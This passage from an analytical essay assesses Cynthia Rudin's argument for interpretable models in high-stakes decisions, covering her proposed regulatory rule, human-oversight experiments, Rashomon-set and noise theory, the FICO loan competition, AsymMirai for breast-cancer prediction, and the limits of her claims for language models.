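The rule does not cover software that outlines a patient's kidneys on a scan before radiotherapy, because a scan is raw data. Even a broader rule would probably exempt it, since a doctor can see the outline on the image and correct it without knowing how the software drew it. Nobody can check a bail prediction this way, because the outcome lies in the future, and if the judge detains the defendant, nobody will find out what he would have done. The exemption is sensible, but it depends on doctors checking the outlines, and a tired doctor with two hundred images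 to review may approve a bad one that would have been easy to correct.

The harder problem is proving that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin's statement did not specify who should do this. The seller of the black box would profit from a poor search, while critics would need data that the seller usually controls. Her proposal for public testing could offer a solution. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already tests facial recognition algorithms that anyone may submit, and she wanted it to test other kinds. If it held data on loans or parole, outside researchers could submit interpretable models, and the seller would lose its permission once one matched the black box's accuracy.

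A failed search for an accurate interpretable model would still be weak evidence that none exists. Even CORELS's guarantee covers only rule lists built from the conditions it was given. A scoring system, or a model with an additional variable, might do better. According to Rudin's statement, for example, the organisers of a 2018 competition on loan data thought accurate interpretable models were impossible, but new algorithms produced them in 2022. A regulator could therefore make any exception temporary. For the same reason, Rudin went too far when she told the Senate that 2HELPS2B was as accurate as any black box "that anyone could construct" from the same data.

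Regulators would also have to decide what "equally accurate" means. A test on 1,000 defendants measures an accuracy of 66% only to within about three percentage points either way, so a small test would make many models look equal. In a very large test, a black box with even a trivial advantage would count as more accurate. Regulators would need to set an acceptable gap in advance, based on how the model will be used. One percentage point may not matter for a tool that schedules inspections, but in a screening programme for a million people it means 10,000 more mistakes. Two models can also have the same accuracy while one misses more cancers and the other raises more false alarms.

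Rudin worded the rule differently on a panel in December 2023, which Banks, de Melo and colleagues published in edited form as *Data Scientists Discuss AI Risks and Opportunities*. She said the default should be to ban uninterpretable AI "from situations that matter", except where the AI is 100% accurate, where interpretability "doesn't mean anything", or where there is no way to create an interpretable system. This version is stricter in that an interpretable model would rule out a black box even if the interpretable model were less accurate, but looser in that a company could claim that interpretability doesn't mean anything for a language model.

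In the Gulan interview, she said policymakers should ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions "unless there's a compelling reason". Under that wording, a regulator could reject a black box that is only slightly more accurate, while the Senate wording would allow it. But a regulator could also accept cost or convenience as a compelling reason. The Senate wording is better because people can at least test whether a black box meets it.

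### Do interpretable models help people catch mistakes?

Rudin told Gulan that black boxes "don't mix well with human oversight", because people either trust them blindly or don't trust them at all. She said a person can follow an interpretable model's decision step by step and catch an error.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions.

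One of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in. When they added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared.

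These participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and the facts about each apartment were correct. In Rudin's best examples, by contrast, the Con Edison engineers and Glenn Rodriguez knew their subject, had a strong reason to look closely, and were dealing with errors in the data. The experiment shows that a readable model is not enough to make an ordinary user a good supervisor, but it does not show that such a model is useless to people like the engineers and Rodriguez.

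Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet itself, again with members of the public. When the model named the wrong bird, people who saw its matching patches still believed it 54% of the time. With GradCAM, a post-hoc heat map, people believed wrong predictions 67% of the time. But GradCAM did better when people had to pick the correct prediction out of four, in cases where the model had been right. They succeeded 71% of the time with GradCAM and 55% with ProtoPNet, compared with 25% by chance, so neither method was clearly better overall.

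In the most relevant recent study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their model, like ProtoPNet, compared parts of each image with parts of earlier ones. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days working alone, 15.7 days with the model's predictions, and 14.3 days when they also saw the matching images. That last improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians got worse. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the images, but most of the measured gain came from the predictions, which a black box could also provide. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by accepting its answers.

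Some evidence also favours Rudin. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a study from her lab, reports that an interpretable network helped clinicians classify EEG patterns. This supports interpretability only if the network helped more than a black box's predictions would have. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports that explanations that used familiar concepts helped drivers predict what an autonomous car would do in surprising situations. This is closer to the evidence Rudin needs, because anticipating mistakes is a large part of supervising a machine.

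*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial on real bail decisions, in which researchers gave a judge scores from the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases. The assessment is the published score mentioned earlier, the kind of tool Rudin's rule would favour. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which analyses the trial, found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

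The trial did not include a black box, so it cannot show that a secret score would have done better. But together with the other experiments, it weakens the claim that interpretability makes human oversight work. The stronger reason for Rudin's rule is that defendants and their lawyers can challenge a published score, which none of these experiments tested.

### The rule and the law

No law in force in 2026 appears to adopt Rudin's rule. The closest comparison is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. When an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, the Act gives that person a right to have the organisation explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act also requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output.

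Unlike Rudin's rule, these duties do not stop a bank from choosing a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The bank can keep the black box and explain its decisions afterwards, a practice Rudin has opposed since 2018.

Rudin kept calling for regulation in the United States. In *Duke Faculty Join Federal Roundtable Focused on AI*, Kingery (2024) reports that she told members of Congress and federal officials that teaching ethics would not solve the problem, because companies "just fire their ethical AI groups". She suggested starting by regulating access to biometric data.

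Her idea still has supporters in Europe. Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who cites Rudin and argues that lawmakers could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads.

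## Her argument from many equally good models, and its limits, 2024 to 2026

Rudin's proposed rule depends on whether an accurate interpretable model exists, which is hard to know before someone has found one. She offers a way to guess. She argues that when outcomes are hard to predict, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She made this case in her John McCarthy Award lecture, summarised in IJCAI's *Interpretable Machine Learning and AI, John McCarthy and I* (2025), in a keynote described in INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), and again in her August 2026 interview with AIhub.

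### Rashomon sets

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that come close to the best one:

$$R(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ L(f)\le L(\hat f)+\varepsilon\}$$

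Here $\mathcal F$ is the class of models being considered, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$, for example the share of cases it gets wrong, and $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest loss. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 31% of the time.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain why a large set of good models should contain simple ones. If 1% of a class of 100,000 models are good, 526 models drawn at random have only about a half-percent chance of including no good ones. So if simple models were scattered through the class like a random draw of that size, at least one would almost certainly be good.

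The main theorem uses two other assumptions because simple models are not drawn at random. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set contains several simple models. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. The result also depends mostly on the first assumption. If the best complex model has a simple neighbour that behaves almost identically, that neighbour will be nearly as accurate, however few other good models there are.

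Their experiments used 38 datasets. They sampled 250,000 decision trees for each split of the data to estimate what fraction were good. Where that fraction was largest, five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, performed within about five percentage points of each other on the training data. (Even there, only about one tree in $10^{39}$ was good.) The pattern fits the theory, but five points is a generous definition of "similar", since it allows 50 extra mistakes per 1,000 patients.

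### What noise does

Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes. Two people with identical records may be released from prison on the same day, and one may be arrested again while the other finds a job. Because their records are identical, no model could use them to predict which person would be arrested.

If a complex model is wrong in 10% of cases and a simple one in 14%, flipping 30% of the outcomes at random brings their error rates closer together. The complex model is now wrong in the 27% of cases where it was right and the outcome flipped, plus the 7% where it was wrong and the outcome stayed the same, or 34% in total. The same calculation gives 35.6% for the simple model. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1.6, so if $\varepsilon$ is two points, the simple model is now in the Rashomon set. Telling the two models apart now takes at least six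 times as many test cases.

Besides shrinking this gap, noise has another effect, which *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes in four steps.

1. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample to the next.
2. Models that look good on the training data then do worse on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on data they have held back, and they switch to a simpler class of models.
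4. A larger fraction of the models in the simpler class are good, so an even simpler one may do as well.

They prove the first step for outcomes that flip at random and for several other kinds of noise. For the second, they prove an upper limit on how much worse a good model can do on new cases, and this limit rises with the variance. The third step describes what a careful analyst does. They prove the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions, including that every leaf of every good tree is right by a clear margin, and also observe it in 19 datasets. They write that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

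The limit in the second step also depends on the amount of data, and its main term roughly halves when the number of cases quadruples. A hospital with 500 patients may have to use a simple model, while a bank with millions of equally noisy loans can fit a more complex one without the same penalty.

Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, a 2024 paper that Rudin co-wrote, calculate how much noise simplifies a model. Many algorithms, including CORELS, charge a penalty $\lambda$ for each additional rule or leaf. If outcomes flip at a rate $\rho$, the best model on average is the one that the cleaner data would give with a penalty of

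$$\frac{\lambda}{1-2\rho}$$

With a penalty of half a percentage point per rule and 30% of outcomes flipped, CORELS keeps a rule only if it improves accuracy on the cleaner data by at least 1.25 points. It drops a rule that improves accuracy on that data by one point, because the flipped outcomes reduce the measured improvement to 0.4 points.

The theorem holds for any class of models with such a penalty. Under the theorem, however, if noise leads to a simpler model, that model has a higher error on the cleaner data. The theorem therefore explains why analysts end up with simple models, but does not show that they lose no accuracy by using them.

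Whether the loss matters depends on where the noise comes from. If chance flipped the outcomes, nobody could have predicted them, and the simple model in the example makes 1.6 extra mistakes per hundred people. If clerks recorded 30% of the outcomes incorrectly, the simple model still makes four extra mistakes per hundred people about what really happened, but the bad records hide most of them. Semenova and colleagues count both chance and clerical errors as noise, but only chance makes the simple model a better substitute.

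Rudin has described these results more strongly than the theorems allow. She told AIhub that when there is noise, simple models will perform as well as complex ones "under very general conditions". She wrote in the abstract of a 2024 workshop talk, *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, that adding complexity often "simply cannot work". The theorems support the more modest conclusion that noise reduces the advantage of complex models and gives analysts a good reason to try simple ones first.

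### Finding the simple model

A good simple model may exist but still be hard to find. Finding the best small decision tree or scoring system can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that older algorithms gave simple models a reputation for inaccuracy. Breiman believed that accuracy generally required complexity. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction, judging them by CART, a program he helped create in 1984. CART chooses a tree's questions one at a time by rules of thumb, so it can miss two that are useful only in combination. Rudin argues that Breiman mistook the limits of his program for the limits of decision trees, though she grants that computers in 1984 could not have done much better.

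Newer algorithms search far more thoroughly. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report finding an accurate seven-leaf tree for a loan dataset in 8.1 seconds. In slides for their paper, Boner and colleagues list eight datasets on reoffending and credit where trees with four to ten leaves matched black boxes. Some of these searches use a black box to save time. They consider only the splits used by boosted trees, a black-box model that adds up many small trees.

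The searches take time. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those designed to produce very small models took significantly longer to train. The extra training time hardly matters for a parole tool that a state will use for years. Rudin's reply is convincing for tables of moderate size, but the new algorithms could still fail on a large enough problem.

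Her team can also list the whole Rashomon set for some kinds of model. Normally, an expert who dislikes a model has to ask a data scientist to change the settings and train another, which Rudin calls the "interaction bottleneck". With the full list, the expert can discard every tree in which more past crimes lower the predicted risk, or look for the tree that treats two groups most equally. One of her team's displays shows the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data. According to ACM ByteCast, a podcast that interviewed her in 2026, such sets can contain millions of models.

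This is an advantage over getting one model at a time, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the model. Two equally accurate trees can disagree about the same defendant, so the choice of tree can determine whether he is released. Rudin and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to measure how uncertain a prediction is. That would help a court only if it saw the disagreements, which a single readable tree doesn't show. Publishing the whole set has its own risk. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports that many good models together can leak far more information about the training data than one small model does.

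### The FICO competition

Rudin's favourite test of accuracy is the loan competition she cited to the Senate, which the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018 with Google and several universities. Contestants had to build a black box that used 23 facts about people's credit history to predict who would default on a loan, and then explain the black box.

Rudin and colleagues later compared seven methods on the data. The table gives each method's accuracy and AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who defaulted as riskier than a random person who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

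| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The last model, which is interpretable, calculates a small score for each group of related facts, such as late payments, and then combines the scores. On these data, interpretability did not reduce performance. This model came first on both measures, although most of the differences are within the variation between test samples. The seven-leaf tree was right about 72% of the time.

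But logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted facts, came second. According to INFORMS, Rudin thinks people missed the power of interpretable models because earlier algorithms, including those for linear models, did not optimise them well enough. The FICO results don't fit that explanation well, because an old linear method was already as accurate as the black boxes. The new algorithms helped here by making accurate models much smaller.

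In a published reply to Breiman's 2001 paper, Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac, as FICO was then called, had already described a scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this result an exception, but Rudin argues that it was the norm.

Equally accurate models can rely on different information, a drawback of the Rashomon effect that also appears in the competition data. When the researchers scrambled an external estimate of each applicant's risk, the loss of the boosted trees rose by 18%, but that of the additive model by only 1%. The additive model relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries. A bank using it could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that her inquiries counted against her, while a bank using an equally accurate model could truthfully give another reason. An interpretable model shows why it made a prediction, but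 does not necessarily show why the applicant is a bad risk.

Rudin and colleagues suggest that success on such a difficult dataset is a good sign for interpretable models elsewhere, but their own theory implies the opposite. If simple models match complex ones because of noise, they should compare best on borrowers whose defaults are unusually hard to predict, and a more predictable group would be a harder test.

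### Other comparisons on tabular data

Researchers outside Rudin's group mostly agree that interpretable models lose little accuracy on tabular data, but they don't find that the loss is always zero. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining difference could matter in a high-stakes decision.

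Much of the recent work concerns additive models, which fit a separate curve for each variable and add up the results. Unlike the linear model that ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores, they can represent a risk that levels off with age. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes a modern version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, as competitive on tabular data. This version can also include interactions between pairs of variables.

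*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models compete well with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many variables in combination. It also reports that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on such data, so matching a neural network is not enough to show that interpretability requires no loss of accuracy. The FICO comparison included boosted trees but no tabular foundation model, a newer kind of neural network that learns from many other tables before being applied to the one in question.

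The additive models that do best in these comparisons may also be harder to interpret than they look. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, notes that different sets of curves can produce the same predictions, so a reader may misinterpret a curve. John urges caution about calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

### AsymMirai

Rudin's main recent example from medicine is a simplified version of Mirai, a neural network from the group of Regina Barzilay, who won the first Squirrel AI Award. Mirai predicts from mammograms whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. It learned from the mammograms of 56,786 patients and did well in tests at seven hospitals on three continents, but nobody could explain its predictions.

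In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) first gave Mirai altered mammograms in which one breast was a mirror image of the other. Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images showed lesions that needed attention. Rudin's team concluded that Mirai relied on differences between the left and right breasts, and built AsymMirai to use only those differences.

AsymMirai passes the four standard mammogram images through the same image-processing layers as Mirai, which turn each region into a list of numbers. It measures how much the numbers differ between matching regions of the two breasts. It keeps the largest difference for each of the two viewing angles, and the average of the two is the predicted risk. A red box shows the doctor which region produced the largest difference.

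The study used 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients. The team compared the two models on a separate part of the data. The comparison included fewer patients at longer intervals because some did not have enough follow-up.

| Cancer within | Patients | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

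All three differences are statistically significant. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so AsymMirai's advantage over chance at five years was about a quarter smaller than Mirai's. Donnelly and colleagues nonetheless call the performance "similar", and INFORMS reports that the simpler model did "nearly as well". Both models did worse for African American women than for white women. At three years, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.06 lower than Mirai's for African American women and 0.04 lower for white women.

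AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92 in a subgroup of 183 patients for whom it had highlighted the same tissue in successive examinations. This result is promising but needs to be confirmed in new patients, because the subgroup was small and the analysis was post hoc.

The red box can make AsymMirai's errors easier to spot, but the simpler model can also make errors that the black-box Mirai avoids. In one woman without cancer, AsymMirai predicted a high risk because her breast was badly positioned in one image. Mirai also predicted a high risk, but only AsymMirai showed a doctor where to look for the mistake. In another woman, an implant was missing from one image, and AsymMirai wrongly predicted a moderate risk, while Mirai correctly predicted a low one.

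These results contradict Rudin's broadest claim. In her 2025 essay, she wrote that the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity "does not exist in the presence of noisy outcomes". Whether a woman will develop cancer within five years is a very noisy outcome, yet there was a trade-off. The likely reason is that mammograms are raw data. A small formula that works directly on pixels cannot closely approximate a neural network, so the theorem's assumption of a simple neighbour fails. Even AsymMirai, like ProtoPNet, needs an unreadable neural network to produce the numbers it compares.

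Rudin also presents the asymmetry finding as a scientific discovery made possible by interpretability. AsymMirai showed that asymmetry alone can predict cancer fairly well, but the first clue came from experiments on an already trained black box, which is close to the post-hoc analysis she usually criticises. AsymMirai's scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with Mirai's, so asymmetry accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. Mirai probably uses other signals that her team has yet to identify.

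### Language models

Rudin does not claim that her argument extends to large language models. She told AIhub that researchers "currently have no idea" how to make them interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability means for them. She considers this important future work. She also expects black boxes to remain in use where mistakes matter little, where people can check the output, and where companies want to keep their technology secret.

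In her 2025 essay, Rudin gives a theoretical reason for the difference. She calls computer vision and language processing "non-noisy" problems, because an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. Without noise, the Rashomon set may be small, and there is no reason to expect it to contain a simple model.

This works for labelling photographs but is less convincing for language. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word, which is a noisy outcome by her own definition because the same opening can continue in many ways. Yet enormous models predict it far better than small ones. The difference probably comes from the amount of data and the complexity of the patterns in it. Language models learn from enough text to pick up very complicated patterns despite the noise, while a few thousand parole records are too few for that.

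Other researchers, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, for example by changing one part and watching how the output changes. Their work does not make a network interpretable in Rudin's sense, because nobody constrained the network to be readable. But unlike the imitation models she criticized in 2018, it describes the network's own calculation. That description can still be wrong, or leave out the part that mattered in a particular case.
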